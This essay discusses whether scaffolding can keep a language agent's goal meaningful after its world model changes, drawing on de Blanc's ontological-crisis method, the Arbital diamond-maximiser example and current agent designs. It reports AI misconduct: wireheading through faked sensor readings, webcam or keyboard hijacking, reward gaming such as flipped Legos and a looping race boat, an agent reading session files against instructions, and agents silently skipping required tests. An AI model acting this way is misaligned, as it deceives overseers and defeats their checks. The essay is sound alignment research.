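# Can agent scaffolding give language models goals that survive a change of world model?

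## Goals, world models and agent scaffolds

A language agent is an AI system made of a large language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, and a layer of program code that lets the model work toward a goal over many steps. Suppose a nature reserve puts such an agent in charge of its ponds, and the staff write an instruction in its files to keep at least 500 striped frogs alive. For a year the instruction is clear. The agent reads the counts, adjusts the water levels and orders repairs to the fences. Then genetic tests show that the striped frogs are two species that look alike, with 480 of one and 40 of the other. The total is 520, so the agent could report success. It could also conclude that the staff wanted to save a species from extinction, and devote nearly all its effort to the 40. Or it could aim for 500 of each. The instruction doesn't specify which, because the staff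 thought all the striped frogs were one species when they wrote it.

People state a goal in terms of some world model, and an agent that learns may replace that model. Can a scaffold of planning loops, memory and tools keep a language model pursuing the same goal after such a change, or does this require something that current models lack?

### World models and two kinds of goal

A *world model* is what an agent uses to predict events and the effects of its actions. The *ontology* of a world model is the set of things and states it can represent, and the agent's goals are defined in terms of these. The reserve agent's world model includes how fast a pond dries out in July. Its ontology contains ponds, fences and, until the laboratory's letter arrived, a single kind of striped frog.

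A language agent's world model is partly in the language model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and partly in text that the program code stores and feeds back to the model. The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini note in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* that the weights stay fixed while such an agent runs. Anything it learns while running therefore reaches it as text. The weights change only when a developer trains the model further or replaces it, and the resulting model may interpret an old goal file using somewhat different concepts.

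Goals divide the same way. A *written goal* is stated in words, in the prompt or in a file that the program code keeps. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's example is "Organize a Valentine's day party", which anyone who opens the file can read. A *trained-in goal* is a tendency, learned in training and stored in the weights, to favour certain outcomes. Nobody can read it directly, and it can differ from what the trainers wanted. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini describe an experiment in which researchers trained a game-playing agent to open chests with keys, in an environment with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to an environment with few chests and many keys, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. Another agent learned to pick up shields in an environment with monsters and kept picking them up where there were no monsters.

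Those agents were game players with no written goal. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also cite InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions. After this training, it explained how to steal without getting caught, so it seemed to have learned to be helpful regardless of harm. A language agent can therefore have a written goal in its files while the model that reads them has learned different tendencies. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's arguments require only that an agent behave as though it had beliefs and desires, so talk of goals here need not imply an inner life.

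### How a language agent works

An *agent scaffold* is the program code around a model that gives it a planning loop, memory and tools. Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) introduced an early and influential scaffold in *Generative Agents*. They built Smallville, a small simulated town similar to the game The Sims, and populated it with 25 agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo. One agent, Isabella Rodriguez, works at a cafe and started with the intention of holding a Valentine's Day party there from 5 to 7 p.m. on February 14.

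At each time step, the game server sends each agent information about the people and objects within its visual range. The scaffold records what the agent perceives as plain sentences ("The refrigerator is empty") in a *memory stream*, a list in which each entry is stored with the times it was created and last used. Park and colleagues also wrote a paragraph describing each character, which the program split at the semicolons and stored in the stream as the character's first memories.

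The stream soon outgrows any prompt, so the scaffold scores all the entries and passes on only the highest that fit:

score = recency + importance + relevance

Each part is rescaled to between 0 and 1. Recency is multiplied by 0.995 for every game hour since the memory was last retrieved, so it halves in a little under six game days. Importance is a rating from 1 to 10 that the model gives each memory when it enters the stream. Cleaning up the room got a 2, and asking a crush out on a date got an 8. Relevance measures how similar in meaning a memory is to the current situation, by comparing numerical representations of the two texts.

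This formula gives goals no priority, so memories about the party compete with memories about the refrigerator for a place in the prompt. To help keep the goal in view, many of the prompts begin with a paragraph summarising the agent's overall goals and disposition. The scaffold generates this paragraph as it runs, and Park and colleagues expected it to change as memories accumulated. So even in 2023, the text that steered an agent was partly the model's restatement and not only the words a person had typed.

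The agent *reflects* when the importance scores of recent events add up to more than 150, which happened two or three times per game day. The scaffold gives the model the last 100 memories and prompts it for three high-level questions that could be answered from them. It then retrieves memories relevant to each question and prompts the model for general insights, with the evidence for each. One such insight was that the character Klaus Mueller is dedicated to his research on gentrification. Insights go back into the stream, where later reflections can build on them. They also affect choices: the Klaus agent chose to spend an hour with the neighbour it had met most often when it had no reflections, but chose Maria, who shares Klaus's interest in research, when it had them. If an agent of this design ever acquired a new category on its own, it would most likely do so during reflection, because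 that is when the model writes general statements that no single observation contains.

The model first plans the day in five to eight blocks, then divides those into hours and the hours into stretches of 5 to 15 minutes. When Park and colleagues left planning out and asked only for the next action, Klaus had lunch at noon, at 12:30 and again at 1. At every step, the scaffold prompts the model to choose between continuing with the plan and reacting to what has just happened, then turns the answer into movement on the map. The Isabella agent invited customers to the party and got help with the decorations, and five agents turned up.

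However, the agents in Smallville never had to change their ontology. An agent's map of the town could go out of date and be updated on the next visit, but every map was part of a single tree of places and objects that Park and colleagues had built by hand. The Isabella agent could learn that its stove was burning, but it never had reason to conclude that "stove" was the wrong category for describing the kitchen.

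### How agents of 2025 and 2026 differ

Much of the design is still in use. According to *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026), most retrieval-based memories still use the three-part score, and the instruction and memory files of today's coding agents still reflect the idea that an agent manages its own memory.

However, much of the skill now comes from training. Park and colleagues produced their agents' behaviour by prompting an existing model. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) covers prompting and two later approaches, supervised learning from examples and learning from rewards. *SENTINEL* (2026) describes the reward-based approach, agentic reinforcement learning. The model calls a tool, receives the environment's response and continues. It earns rewards for finishing the task or for single steps, and training uses those rewards to adjust its weights.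 The model learns from situations its own actions created, whereas supervised learning trains it to imitate someone else's actions. Agentic reinforcement learning produces better agents, but it may also train goals into them, because a reward for finishing tasks can shape what a model favours as well as what it can do, as in the example of the chests and keys.

Scaffolds have meanwhile grown more varied. Rombaut (2026), in *Inside the Scaffold*, read the source code of 13 open-source coding agents. Seven rely mainly on a loop in which the model writes a thought, takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Eleven combine two or more kinds of loop, such as planning before execution or repairing code until the tests pass. Papers also use different terms for the parts of a scaffold. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, reserves "scaffolding" for assembling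 the agent before the first prompt and calls the code that runs it afterwards a "harness", while *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) uses "harness" for prompts, tools, memory and control logic together. An agent scaffold in the broad sense includes all of these.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, its *context window*, and on long tasks the output of tools fills that window quickly. Scaffolds usually handle this by *compaction*, in which a model summarises the conversation so far and the scaffold starts afresh from the summary. OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025) presented the company's first model trained specifically to work across repeated compactions, and reported that it had stayed on single tasks for more than 24 hours. But *Context engineering* (He, 2026), a guide for developers from Anthropic, calls compaction "lossy by design". In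 a test in *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), ten facts that existed only in the conversation disappeared at the first summary and stayed absent from 106 of 108 forced compactions. Toward the end, the agent searched the scaffold's session files on disk to reconstruct them, against its instructions.

Developers address this in several ways. Gemini CLI, one of the agents in Rombaut's study, checks each summary for missing information. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a system that keeps the full log of a session outside the context window, so the agent can reread any part of it.

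Scaffolds commonly preserve a goal by inserting it into the context again. Bui found that an early version of the coding agent OpenDev, which kept only recent messages, lost the user's original goal after 10 turns. Even when the instructions stayed in the context window, an agent told to run tests after every edit would comply at first, then quietly stop after about 20 tool calls. OpenDev now checks for eight warning signs, such as the agent claiming to be finished while to-do items remain open, and responds by placing a short reminder at the end of the conversation, where it has the most influence. OpenAI's coding agent Codex goes further with a Goal mode, which OpenAI says uses the goal text as both the starting prompt and the test of completion. *Using Goals in Codex* recommends this mode for work in which the next step depends on what the agent learns as it goes.

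Categories can change during just that kind of work. Reinsertion counters *goal drift*, the movement of an agent's behaviour away from its written goal over time, by preserving the goal's wording. In the reserve, it would restore the sentence about 500 striped frogs after every summary, but the sentence would still be as ambiguous as before.

The amount of work the scaffold has to do also varies from model to model. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to wrap up tasks too early as it approached its context limit, and added resets to the scaffold to prevent this. Claude Opus 4.5 no longer did this, so the resets became "dead weight". Similarly, *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* cites an earlier comparison in which stronger models and more reasoning often brought larger gains than the choice among scaffold variants. A weakness in today's agents may therefore disappear with a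 better scaffold or with the next model.

### Three sizes of change

The mildest change to an agent's world model is a new fact that fits its existing categories, for example that a pond has dried up, a fence is down or a test fails. The agent revises its plan, but its goal still means the same thing. Language agents handle such changes constantly, and a scaffold that stores observations and replans will often be enough.

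A category can also split or merge. The frogs are an example of a split. A merger would occur if two kinds of newt on the staff's list turned out to be the males and females of one species. In both cases the old term could still refer to something, but it is no longer obvious what, so somebody has to decide. This decision is called *rebinding*. An agent may make it deliberately, by asking the staff or working out what they wanted, or by default, by continuing to add up the same column in a spreadsheet.

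The largest change replaces the world model's basic categories. The reserve agent might, for example, come to rely on a much better predictive model that tracks genes and the flow of nutrients but has no entry for individual animals, let alone striped ones. Its goal would then have no obvious counterpart in the terms it uses to predict and plan. Someone who has organised their life around serving God and then stops believing is in a similar position. When an agent's goal is not well defined in its new ontology, the situation is called an *ontological crisis*.

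The size of a change depends on the goal as well as the discovery. For an agent whose only task is to mend fences, the second species of frog just adds a fact. The boundaries are also blurry, since a long series of splits and mergers can add up to a new world model without any single step looking like a crisis.

### Persistence and robustness

*Task persistence* means continuing to act on a written goal while the ontology stays the same. *Goal robustness* means continuing, after the ontology changes, to pursue what the goal's author meant it to refer to.

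There are three main positions on whether scaffolding can give a language model goals that survive a change of world model. The first is that a capable model with a suitable scaffold can keep its goal through such a change. The second is that current models lack something this requires, and that a scaffold cannot provide it. The third is that no agent of any kind keeps a goal unchanged when it adopts new concepts.

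## How a goal can lose its meaning when the world model changes

The three positions disagree about a problem that is older than language agents. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a particular temperature. The agent models the world with classical physics, in which temperature depends on how atoms move, so its goal is defined in terms of atoms. Then it switches to quantum physics, where atoms aren't fundamental and the new ontology may not include them. The agent now predicts the world better, but it can't tell which of the predicted states it should prefer.

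De Blanc wanted a systematic way to translate the goal. Before anyone switched the agent on, a programmer would write the goal in terms of an ontology that people understand, and a procedure would extend it to every other ontology the agent might adopt. He offered his own method as a first attempt, to get others working on the problem.

### De Blanc's translation method

The goal is a *utility function*, U, which assigns a score to every state in the old ontology, O₀. When the agent adopts a more accurate ontology, O₁, U has no scores for the new states. De Blanc therefore looks for a map, φ (phi), from the new states back to the old ones. To score a new state, the agent uses φ to find the corresponding old state, then looks up that state's score. The combined function, U∘φ, is the agent's new goal.

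A new state may not correspond to exactly one old state, so φ gives the probability that it corresponds to each old state. If a new state corresponds with probability 0.7 to an old state worth 10 and with probability 0.3 to one worth 0, its score is 7.

De Blanc sets three requirements for φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and the names of the states should make no difference.
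2. If the two models have identical structure (mathematicians call them *isomorphic*), φ should match each state with its exact counterpart.
3. If they have nearly identical structure, φ should come close to such a match.

The last requirement matters most. De Blanc expects two models of the same reality to resemble that reality, and therefore each other.

To make "structure" precise, he uses *finite state models*. The agent is always in one of a fixed number of states, which it can't observe directly. At each step it acts, moves to a state that depends on the action and the previous state, and receives an observation that depends on the new state. The transition and the observation can both involve chance, so a model consists of one table of transition probabilities for each action x, called Tˣ, and one table of observation probabilities, called A. When the ontology changes, the old and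 new models share the same possible actions and observations.

The method also needs a second map, from old states to new ones. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse. With a good pair of maps, each model can simulate the other, which computer scientists call *bisimulation*. If we translate a new state into the old ontology, use the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translate the prediction back, the result should be close to what the new model predicts directly.

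De Blanc measures closeness by the *Kullback-Leibler divergence*. For two probability distributions P and Q,

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log [P(i) / Q(i)]

This is zero when P and Q are the same, and it becomes large when Q gives a low probability to something that P treats as likely. Here P is a model's own prediction and Q is the prediction made by way of the other model. Each column of a table holds the prediction for one state, so the divergence between two tables is the sum over their columns. De Blanc chooses φ and φ⁻¹ together to minimise

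Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

The first term measures how well the old model can replace the new one in predicting the effects of actions, and the second measures how well it can do so in predicting observations. The other two terms make the same comparisons with the models swapped. De Blanc's printed formula has an extra map in each observation term, which makes the table sizes incompatible, so the version here follows his explanation in words.

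### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc tried the method on an agent in a corridor. The agent can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It first believes the corridor has four cells, then discovers it has five.

A simple search program, which started from random values and kept any change that reduced the total, settled on several different solutions. The best of ten runs gave this φ:

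| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The ends of the new corridor match the ends of the old one, and the new middle cell is about half old cell 2 and half old cell 3. The old goal assigned 1 to old cell 4 and 0 to the others. U∘φ, the bottom row of the table, is therefore 1 at the right end of the longer corridor and 0 everywhere else, which agrees with common sense.

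The right end is an easy case, however, because the agent can see when it is there. De Blanc did not try a goal in the middle of the corridor, but the result follows from his φ. If the goal had been to stand in the third of the four cells, the new scores would be the third row of φ: 0, 0, 0.496, 1, 0. The goal would then be spread over two cells, and an agent that maximises its score would walk to new cell 4.

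In the short corridor, the third cell from the left was also the second from the right. In the long corridor, these are different cells, and the method favors the second from the right. If the programmer chose the third cell because it was three steps from the door on the left, the agent will now stand in the wrong place. Neither model contains the programmer's reason, so comparing them could not recover it.

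The translation is also less accurate in the middle than at the ends. If the agent steps right from new cell 3, it should reach new cell 4. But when the step is worked out through the old model with de Blanc's numbers, new cell 4 has a probability of only 0.36, and new cell 5 has 0.50. De Blanc observes that translating a state and then back nearly recovers the original. That holds well for the ends, but new cell 3 comes back as itself only 28% of the time.

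Something similar would happen with the frogs in the nature reserve. The old model has one number for striped frogs, and the new model has two, one for each species. Both models must predict the same counts from the ponds, so φ would most likely add the two numbers. The sum of 480 and 40 is 520, so the goal counts as met under U∘φ. It would still count as met if all 40 of the rarer frogs died and the other species grew to 500. A translated goal can therefore be well defined and still not be what its author wanted.

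### What the method requires

De Blanc calls his method ad hoc. It works only for finite state models and takes too much computation for large ones. He left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents whose sensors or motors change. The search also returns a φ for any pair of models, even two with little in common. A large remaining divergence could indicate that the translation is poor, but de Blanc sets no threshold for it.

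The greatest limitation is that somebody has to write out both ontologies in full, with every state and the effect of every action. A few small tables were enough for the corridor, but no such tables exist for a language model.

De Blanc's first requirement also fits language agents badly. It makes the names of states irrelevant, so his method relies only on explicit structure. A language agent has very little of that structure, and its written goal consists entirely of names. The agent may be able to use evidence that he left out, such as the ordinary meaning of "endangered" or the reasons people usually have for counting frogs, but it can't use his method to check the result.

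### Goals about the agent's own inputs

An agent could avoid translation if its goal referred only to its own observations. Any new ontology must still predict the agent's sensor readings, so a goal about those readings keeps its meaning. The temperature agent, for example, could aim to keep a thermometer at 20 degrees, regardless of what it later learns about atoms. De Blanc's example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, which always tries to maximise the values arriving in its reward channel. People and other animals also learn partly from reward signals.

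De Blanc considers this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent want it to change the world, and a signal only stands in for that change. An agent whose goal is the signal may find it easier to interfere with the signal, because a measuring device is usually much smaller than the thing it measures and so easier to control. Researchers call this *wireheading*. The temperature agent, for example, could hold a match under its thermometer. *Concept Extrapolation* (Franklin, Gorman and colleagues, 2023) describes an AI system that has to minimise atmospheric carbon dioxide, as measured by a network of sensors, and does so by generating false readings.

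*Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* mathematically develops an option between these two, defining a goal by what an experiment would show. Two states count as the same if no sequence of actions could ever reveal a difference between them, and the reward depends on the possible results of experiments instead of on the states' names. Since every ontology has to predict those results, a reward of this kind is defined in all of them. The essay proves that for any such reward there is an experiment that eventually ends and gives an unbiased estimate of the reward in the state where it began.

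The agent doesn't have to run the experiment all the time. In one of the essay's examples, an agent makes paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter on a window to look, but this sets off machinery that ruins the paperclips, so the agent mostly keeps the shutter closed and relies on its predictions. A goal about the current view through the window would give it no reason to make paperclips that it can't see.

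This approach can't express a goal about something that no experiment would detect, which is probably a small loss. Choosing the experiment is a bigger problem. If the reserve's goal means "what a ranger would count by eye", there are 520 frogs. If it means "what a genetic test would find for each species", there are 480 of one species and 40 of the other. A definition by experiment settles what the goal means only if its author picks the right experiment beforehand. It also leaves some room for tampering, since fake evidence that produced the desired result in the chosen experiment would earn the full reward.

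### The diamond maximiser

A well-known thought experiment in *Ontology identification problem* shows what can go wrong when the goal is about the world. The article is from Arbital, a website that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky started. Programmers must write a program that turns as much of the universe as possible into diamond. The program has unlimited computing power and no rivals, which removes many other difficulties. Diamond also seems to have an exact definition: carbon atoms each bonded to four other carbon atoms. If programmers can't specify even this goal in a way that survives new discoveries, they are unlikely to succeed with "welfare" or "health".

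The programmers may not know what diamonds are ultimately made of. A carbon nucleus contains six protons, and protons contain quarks, but quarks may be made of something nobody has found. Arbital calls this problem *unknown substrate*. Even if the programmers knew physics perfectly, they might not know how the agent's model represents diamonds, which is the problem of *unknown representation*.

AIXI illustrates the problem of representation. Its hypotheses about the world are computer programs, and it judges them by how well they predict its sensory input. One of these programs might model the world accurately down to the last atom. But programs can be written in endlessly many ways, and there is no general rule for finding which part of an arbitrary program represents diamonds. The programmers understand only the output, such as a prediction of what a webcam will show. If they reward pictures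 of diamonds, AIXI can get the reward by taking control of the webcam and feeding it pictures.

Suppose the programmers instead choose the representation in advance. They know only the physics of around 1900, so they build an agent that considers only universes made of classical atoms. Every carbon atom in these universes has the label 6, and the goal is to maximise the number of 6s bonded to exactly four other 6s. The agent can now calculate the amount of diamond in any future it considers.

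The real universe does not consist of classical atoms, so every hypothesis this agent can consider is false. When physicists run quantum experiments, the agent still has to explain the results. The simplest explanation open to it is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's webcam. The agent then tries to maximise diamond in the universe that contains the computer, and nobody can predict what it would do in ours as a result.

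In effect, this agent cares only about carbon that is fundamental. An agent that gives no probability to a universe made of quarks behaves exactly like one that believes in quarks but doesn't care what happens in any universe that has them. The agent still pursues the same goal as persistently as ever, so reinserting the goal's wording would make no difference.

The agent could also respond to nuclear physics as common sense suggests, by deciding that a carbon atom was always a nucleus with six protons, surrounded by electrons, and counting those. This is rebinding, and according to Arbital nobody had even a candidate formula for it. De Blanc's φ arguably is one, but only for worlds small enough to write out. Programming the agent with today's physics would not remove the need for a formula, because physicists have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something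 deeper. Rebinding also involves decisions that physics doesn't settle, such as whether the heavier carbon-14 counts as carbon, and these can amount to value judgements.

### Models with several levels

The Arbital article expects this problem to arise long before a scientific revolution on the scale of quantum physics. A practical agent couldn't represent the world atom by atom, so it would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor, and it would know roughly how these levels fit together. Its goal would have to keep referring to the right things as the agent added, dropped or reorganised levels. If the agent adopted a more efficient way to represent diamonds, its goal could stop referring to them, even if it had learned nothing new about what diamonds are.

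Language agents are more likely to face this kind of change than a new physics. The reserve agent, for example, might find that it predicts better by tracking ponds, and gradually stop recording individual frogs. When the Arbital article was written, no one had a mathematical account of how to assign probabilities across such levels, even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

The article proposes ways to make rebinding easier. Programmers could restrict the agent to models written in a language of objects, categories and causes, so that people could find things in them. A fixed search program would then look for diamonds by description, such as things bonded to four similar things in a tetrahedral arrangement, or for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. The agent would rerun the search after each change to the model, so it wouldn't matter if diamonds had moved to another category.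 But a search can return several matches, in which case the article recommends asking the programmers.

### Asking the programmers

An agent that asks its programmers for help must be able to identify them, and its concept of a programmer may also depend on the old ontology. If its instructions describe programmers as beings made of carbon atoms, and its new world model contains only quantum fields, it may no longer be able to locate any programmers. The instructions could instead define programmers by the agent's inputs, such as whatever types on a certain keyboard, but then the agent might take control of the keyboard and type the answer itself.

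An unsigned comment on the article objects that this gets learning wrong. An agent has to learn what a programmer is, and it can relearn this by the same means under a new theory. More likely, its beliefs about programmers would adjust automatically along with its beliefs about physics. A later comment adds that the philosopher Nick Bostrom seemed to have reached the same objection independently, and blames the diamond example for tempting people to write a model of the world by hand and point to the diamonds in it. Still, the commenter accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem.

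The objection is especially strong for language agents. Nobody defines "programmer" or "frog" for them, because they learn such words from an enormous amount of text. People who study quantum physics don't lose track of their colleagues, and a language model trained on what people write may not either. The regress also requires the same discovery to upset both the goal and the agent's idea of whom to ask. A genetic test that divides the striped frogs doesn't change the staff's email addresses, so the agent can still ask them.

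The person can become unclear in more ordinary ways, though. The reserve might merge with another whose staff have different priorities, or the agent might start receiving its instructions from other AI agents that act for the staff. "Ask the staff" then needs rebinding as well. Asking also helps only if the agent realises there is something to ask. The reserve agent's total is above its target, so nothing forces it to consider the question.

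### Later formal work

In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) found that little formal work had followed de Blanc's paper, and argued that the term "ontology identification problem" covers several problems of different difficulty. Some changes alter a model's *granularity*, meaning how finely it divides the same environment, as when physicists found parts inside the atom. The frogs are a case of this. Other changes alter the *context*, as when a gesture that is harmless in one culture is an insult in another. Pärnpuu also observed that the problem was not yet a practical one, because programmers could always revise a system's categories by hand. That safeguard is weaker now that coding agents work alone for a day at a time.

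Franklin and colleagues argue that, outside mathematics, a concept stands for a bundle of features that usually occur together, and that it can break down when they no longer do. Death once meant that the heart had stopped, which worked as a definition because permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain followed. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and restart it. A police AI with the old definition would arrest them for causing deaths. Franklin and colleagues call this problem *model splintering*. Their remedy is *concept extrapolation*, which means extending a concept to new conditions while keeping as much of its meaning as possible. The corridor's third cell splintered in the same way, since "third from the left" and "second from the right" had always picked out the same place. Their short primer sets concept extrapolation as an aim but gives no algorithm for achieving it.

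Examples from people could supply some of the missing meaning. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a person and an AI model that describe events using different features, and assumes that a linear rule translates one set into the other. Then the person's judgements on cases they understand can fully determine the goal, provided that those cases vary enough in the relevant features. Old examples may not help the reserve agent, because they may not vary enough. The staff had always judged the striped frogs as one group, so none of their past decisions shows how they would trade one species against the other. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) proves conditions under which one model's concepts are guaranteed to translate into another's.

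The greatest limitation of de Blanc's approach is that a person must write the explicit model, and language models may have made this less severe. *OPINE-World* (2026) describes a language-model agent for ARC-AGI-3, a test in which AI systems must work out how unfamiliar environments behave. The agent knows which actions it can take, but not what they do. It describes the objects and their properties in words, tracks its uncertainty about them, and writes Python programs that predict the effect of each action. The result comes close to the explicit model de Blanc needed. However, the agent also treats its goal as unknown and forms hypotheses about what the environment rewards. It has no earlier goal to carry over when its ontology changes, so although it builds the models that a translation would need, it does not translate a goal between them.

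### What a language agent would have to do

The Arbital article describes a series of test problems that can serve as a standard. First, an agent learns its own model of an environment and pursues a goal about something it cannot sense directly, such as the cause of the cause of what it observes. Then new information changes the model, and the agent has to smoothly adjust what it pursues. In the hardest version, the environment is truly ambiguous, and the agent must act sensibly while several readings of its goal remain possible.

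A language agent would not need a general formula to meet this standard, since people have none and are still considered to have goals. At the reserve, the agent would have to treat its goal as being about the frogs rather than the spreadsheet. It would also have to notice, unprompted, that "striped frogs" no longer refers to a single thing to protect. It could then look for the staff's purpose in their grant applications and earlier decisions, or ask them. While it waited for an answer, it could protect the 40 rarer frogs and keep the total above 500, which would be reasonable on most readings of the goal.

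The agent would also have to act on the new reading afterwards. If it writes a thoughtful note about the two species but goes back to the old total after the next compaction, it has given the words their new meaning only in that note.

Finally, the agent must not choose an interpretation of its goal because it is easy to satisfy. The Arbital article calls for a proof that an agent has no incentive to influence how its goal is identified. In that article, what counts as diamond is a fact about the past, which the agent's choices can't change. Likewise, in the reserve example, what the staff meant doesn't depend on which interpretation would let the agent report success today.

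## The case that a scaffolded language model can keep its goal

The most optimistic position starts from the fact that a language agent's goal is a sentence, which the agent can reread after learning something new. De Blanc's agent instead had a table of scores with one entry for each state it knew about, and the table became useless once the states changed.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini make the fullest case for relying on this. Their paper is about whether people will lose control of advanced AI, and in it they consider how an agent would behave in unforeseen situations. They don't discuss ontological crises, but their reasoning extends naturally to a change of ontology.

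### A goal in plain English

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast language agents with agents that learn a goal from rewards. In one example, researchers wanted an agent to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip red bricks upside down. In another, an agent in a boat-racing game earned points for hitting targets along the course, so it circled a lagoon hitting the same targets and never finished. The developer of a language agent would write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" or "Try to win the race", and the model has enough common sense to rule out both tricks.

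They also expect common sense to stop a language agent from treating a means as an end, as the game-playing agent did when it went on collecting useless keys. A language agent with the written goal of opening chests would plan to collect only as many keys as it had chests to open.

A third experiment comes closer to a change of ontology. Researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then made it choose between a red diagonal line and a yellow gem. It tended to choose the gem. Colour and shape had always occurred together in training, so training hadn't determined which of them was the goal, just as nothing in de Blanc's short corridor distinguished "third from the left" from "second from the right". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reply that you can simply tell a language agent which one to care about, even if the two always occur together in the world it starts in.

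That works when the author already knows about both colour and shape, but the nature reserve's staff didn't know there were two species to tell apart. When the change comes from a discovery, the argument has to rely on the model's common sense rather than the author's foresight.

Their last argument is that people can read what the agent is doing. We understand other people by learning what they believe, want and plan, even though nobody can follow their neurons. Nobody can follow the calculations inside the model either, but a language agent keeps its beliefs, goals and plans in its files as sentences. A second model could grade every plan for effectiveness and danger, and the scaffold could block the ones that fail. Or the scaffold could run ten copies of the model and act only when all ten recommend the same plan.

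### Rereading the goal after a discovery

Applied to a change of ontology, the argument needs five premises:

1. The scaffold stores the goal as a sentence, which stays the same when the agent's beliefs change.
2. Whenever the agent plans, the model reads this sentence together with what the agent now believes.
3. The model has enough common sense to work out what the sentence's author would want in the new situation.
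4. The agent acts on that reading, and gives up any earlier means that no longer serve it.
5. If the reading is wrong, people can see this in the plan and correct it.

If all five hold, rebinding doesn't require a formula. After the laboratory's letter arrives, the reserve agent rereads its instruction alongside the news about the two species. The model has learned from its training text that reserves usually count animals to stop a species dying out, and that a population of 40 is dangerously small. The names, which de Blanc's method throws away, can therefore lead the agent to the right answer, a plan that protects the rarer frogs and puts the question to the staff.

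On this argument, the reserve agent also avoids the problem in the diamond example, where programmers defined "carbon" in terms of the physics of 1900. The model interprets "striped frogs" each time the agent plans, using the information the agent has by then, rather than relying on a fixed definition.

### The mining submersible

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini test their view on a deliberately extreme case. A language agent runs a submersible that mines minerals from the deep seabed, where it cannot contact its human overseers. It encounters a new form of life that behaves in complex and intelligent ways, and the mining harms these creatures. Neither the agent's memory nor the model's training data describes them.

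Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expect that the agent would be able to think about the creatures. Image software such as Meta's Segment Anything Model can pick out arbitrary objects, and the agent could reason about the creatures under a makeshift label such as "new lifeform". Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini are less confident that the agent would behave well. They concede a "real danger" that it would keep mining, and accept that this could count as *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system pursues the wrong goal once conditions differ from those in training. Earlier in the paper, they argued that written goals effectively eliminate the worry about goal misgeneralisation.

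They reply that a human in charge of the submersible might carry on mining too, so they aren't convinced that a language agent is more likely to go wrong. The agent might even be safer, since developers could add automatic systems to monitor its behaviour. They also expect the agent to keep writing out its reasons, so its behaviour would remain understandable even if it was bad.

Comparing the agent with a human is reasonable when deciding which to put in charge of a submersible, but it doesn't show that the agent would keep its goal, because both could fail. The monitoring system would also have its own ontology. If its programmers had set it to detect harm to people and to known species, harm to the creatures wouldn't trigger it. A monitor built on a language model would be more flexible, but it would need the same judgement that the agent had failed to show. And because the submersible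 would have no link to the surface, nobody would read the agent's reasons until the damage was done.

The submersible's problem is easier than the reserve agent's in one respect. "Minerals" still refers to the same rocks, so the submersible doesn't need to reinterpret any word in its instruction. It only needs to recognise that following the instruction now has a downside that the people who wrote it never considered. The reserve agent has to decide what its central term refers to, but it can email the reserve's staff. A submersible that discovered that the nodules it was collecting were the creatures' eggs would face both difficulties, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini don't consider a case like that.

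### Herd's early case

Others reached similar conclusions in 2023, when programs such as Auto-GPT and BabyAGI first put GPT-4 in a loop that split a goal into subtasks and worked through them. Herd (2023), in *Agentized LLMs will change the alignment landscape*, was alarmed by how easy such agents were to build, but thought they might make important parts of alignment much easier. These agents take their goals in English and reason about them much as people do, and he expected that reasoning to improve with better models. He also considered them very easy to interpret, because they "think in English".

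He listed the weaknesses as well. An agent can misinterpret its starting goal, or lose it among its subgoals, and its behaviour will shift over time if it keeps learning. (He later came to worry that a capable agent might reason its way to different goals.)

One reader who had tried both programs replied that they went off track even when writing blog posts from a list. The reader concluded that ordinary chats had depended more than they had realised on a person's constant corrections. The complaint about long tasks is now badly out of date, but the remark about corrections still matters for rebinding, because an agent working alone has to notice an ambiguity before it can resolve it, whereas in a chat the person clears up each one as it arises.

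### Anchors outside the ontology

If the model misreads the goal, rereading it may only repeat the mistake. A second argument for the optimistic position is therefore meant to rely less on the model's reading. The scaffold can tie the goal to an *anchor*, a check outside the agent whose result doesn't depend on how the agent describes the world.

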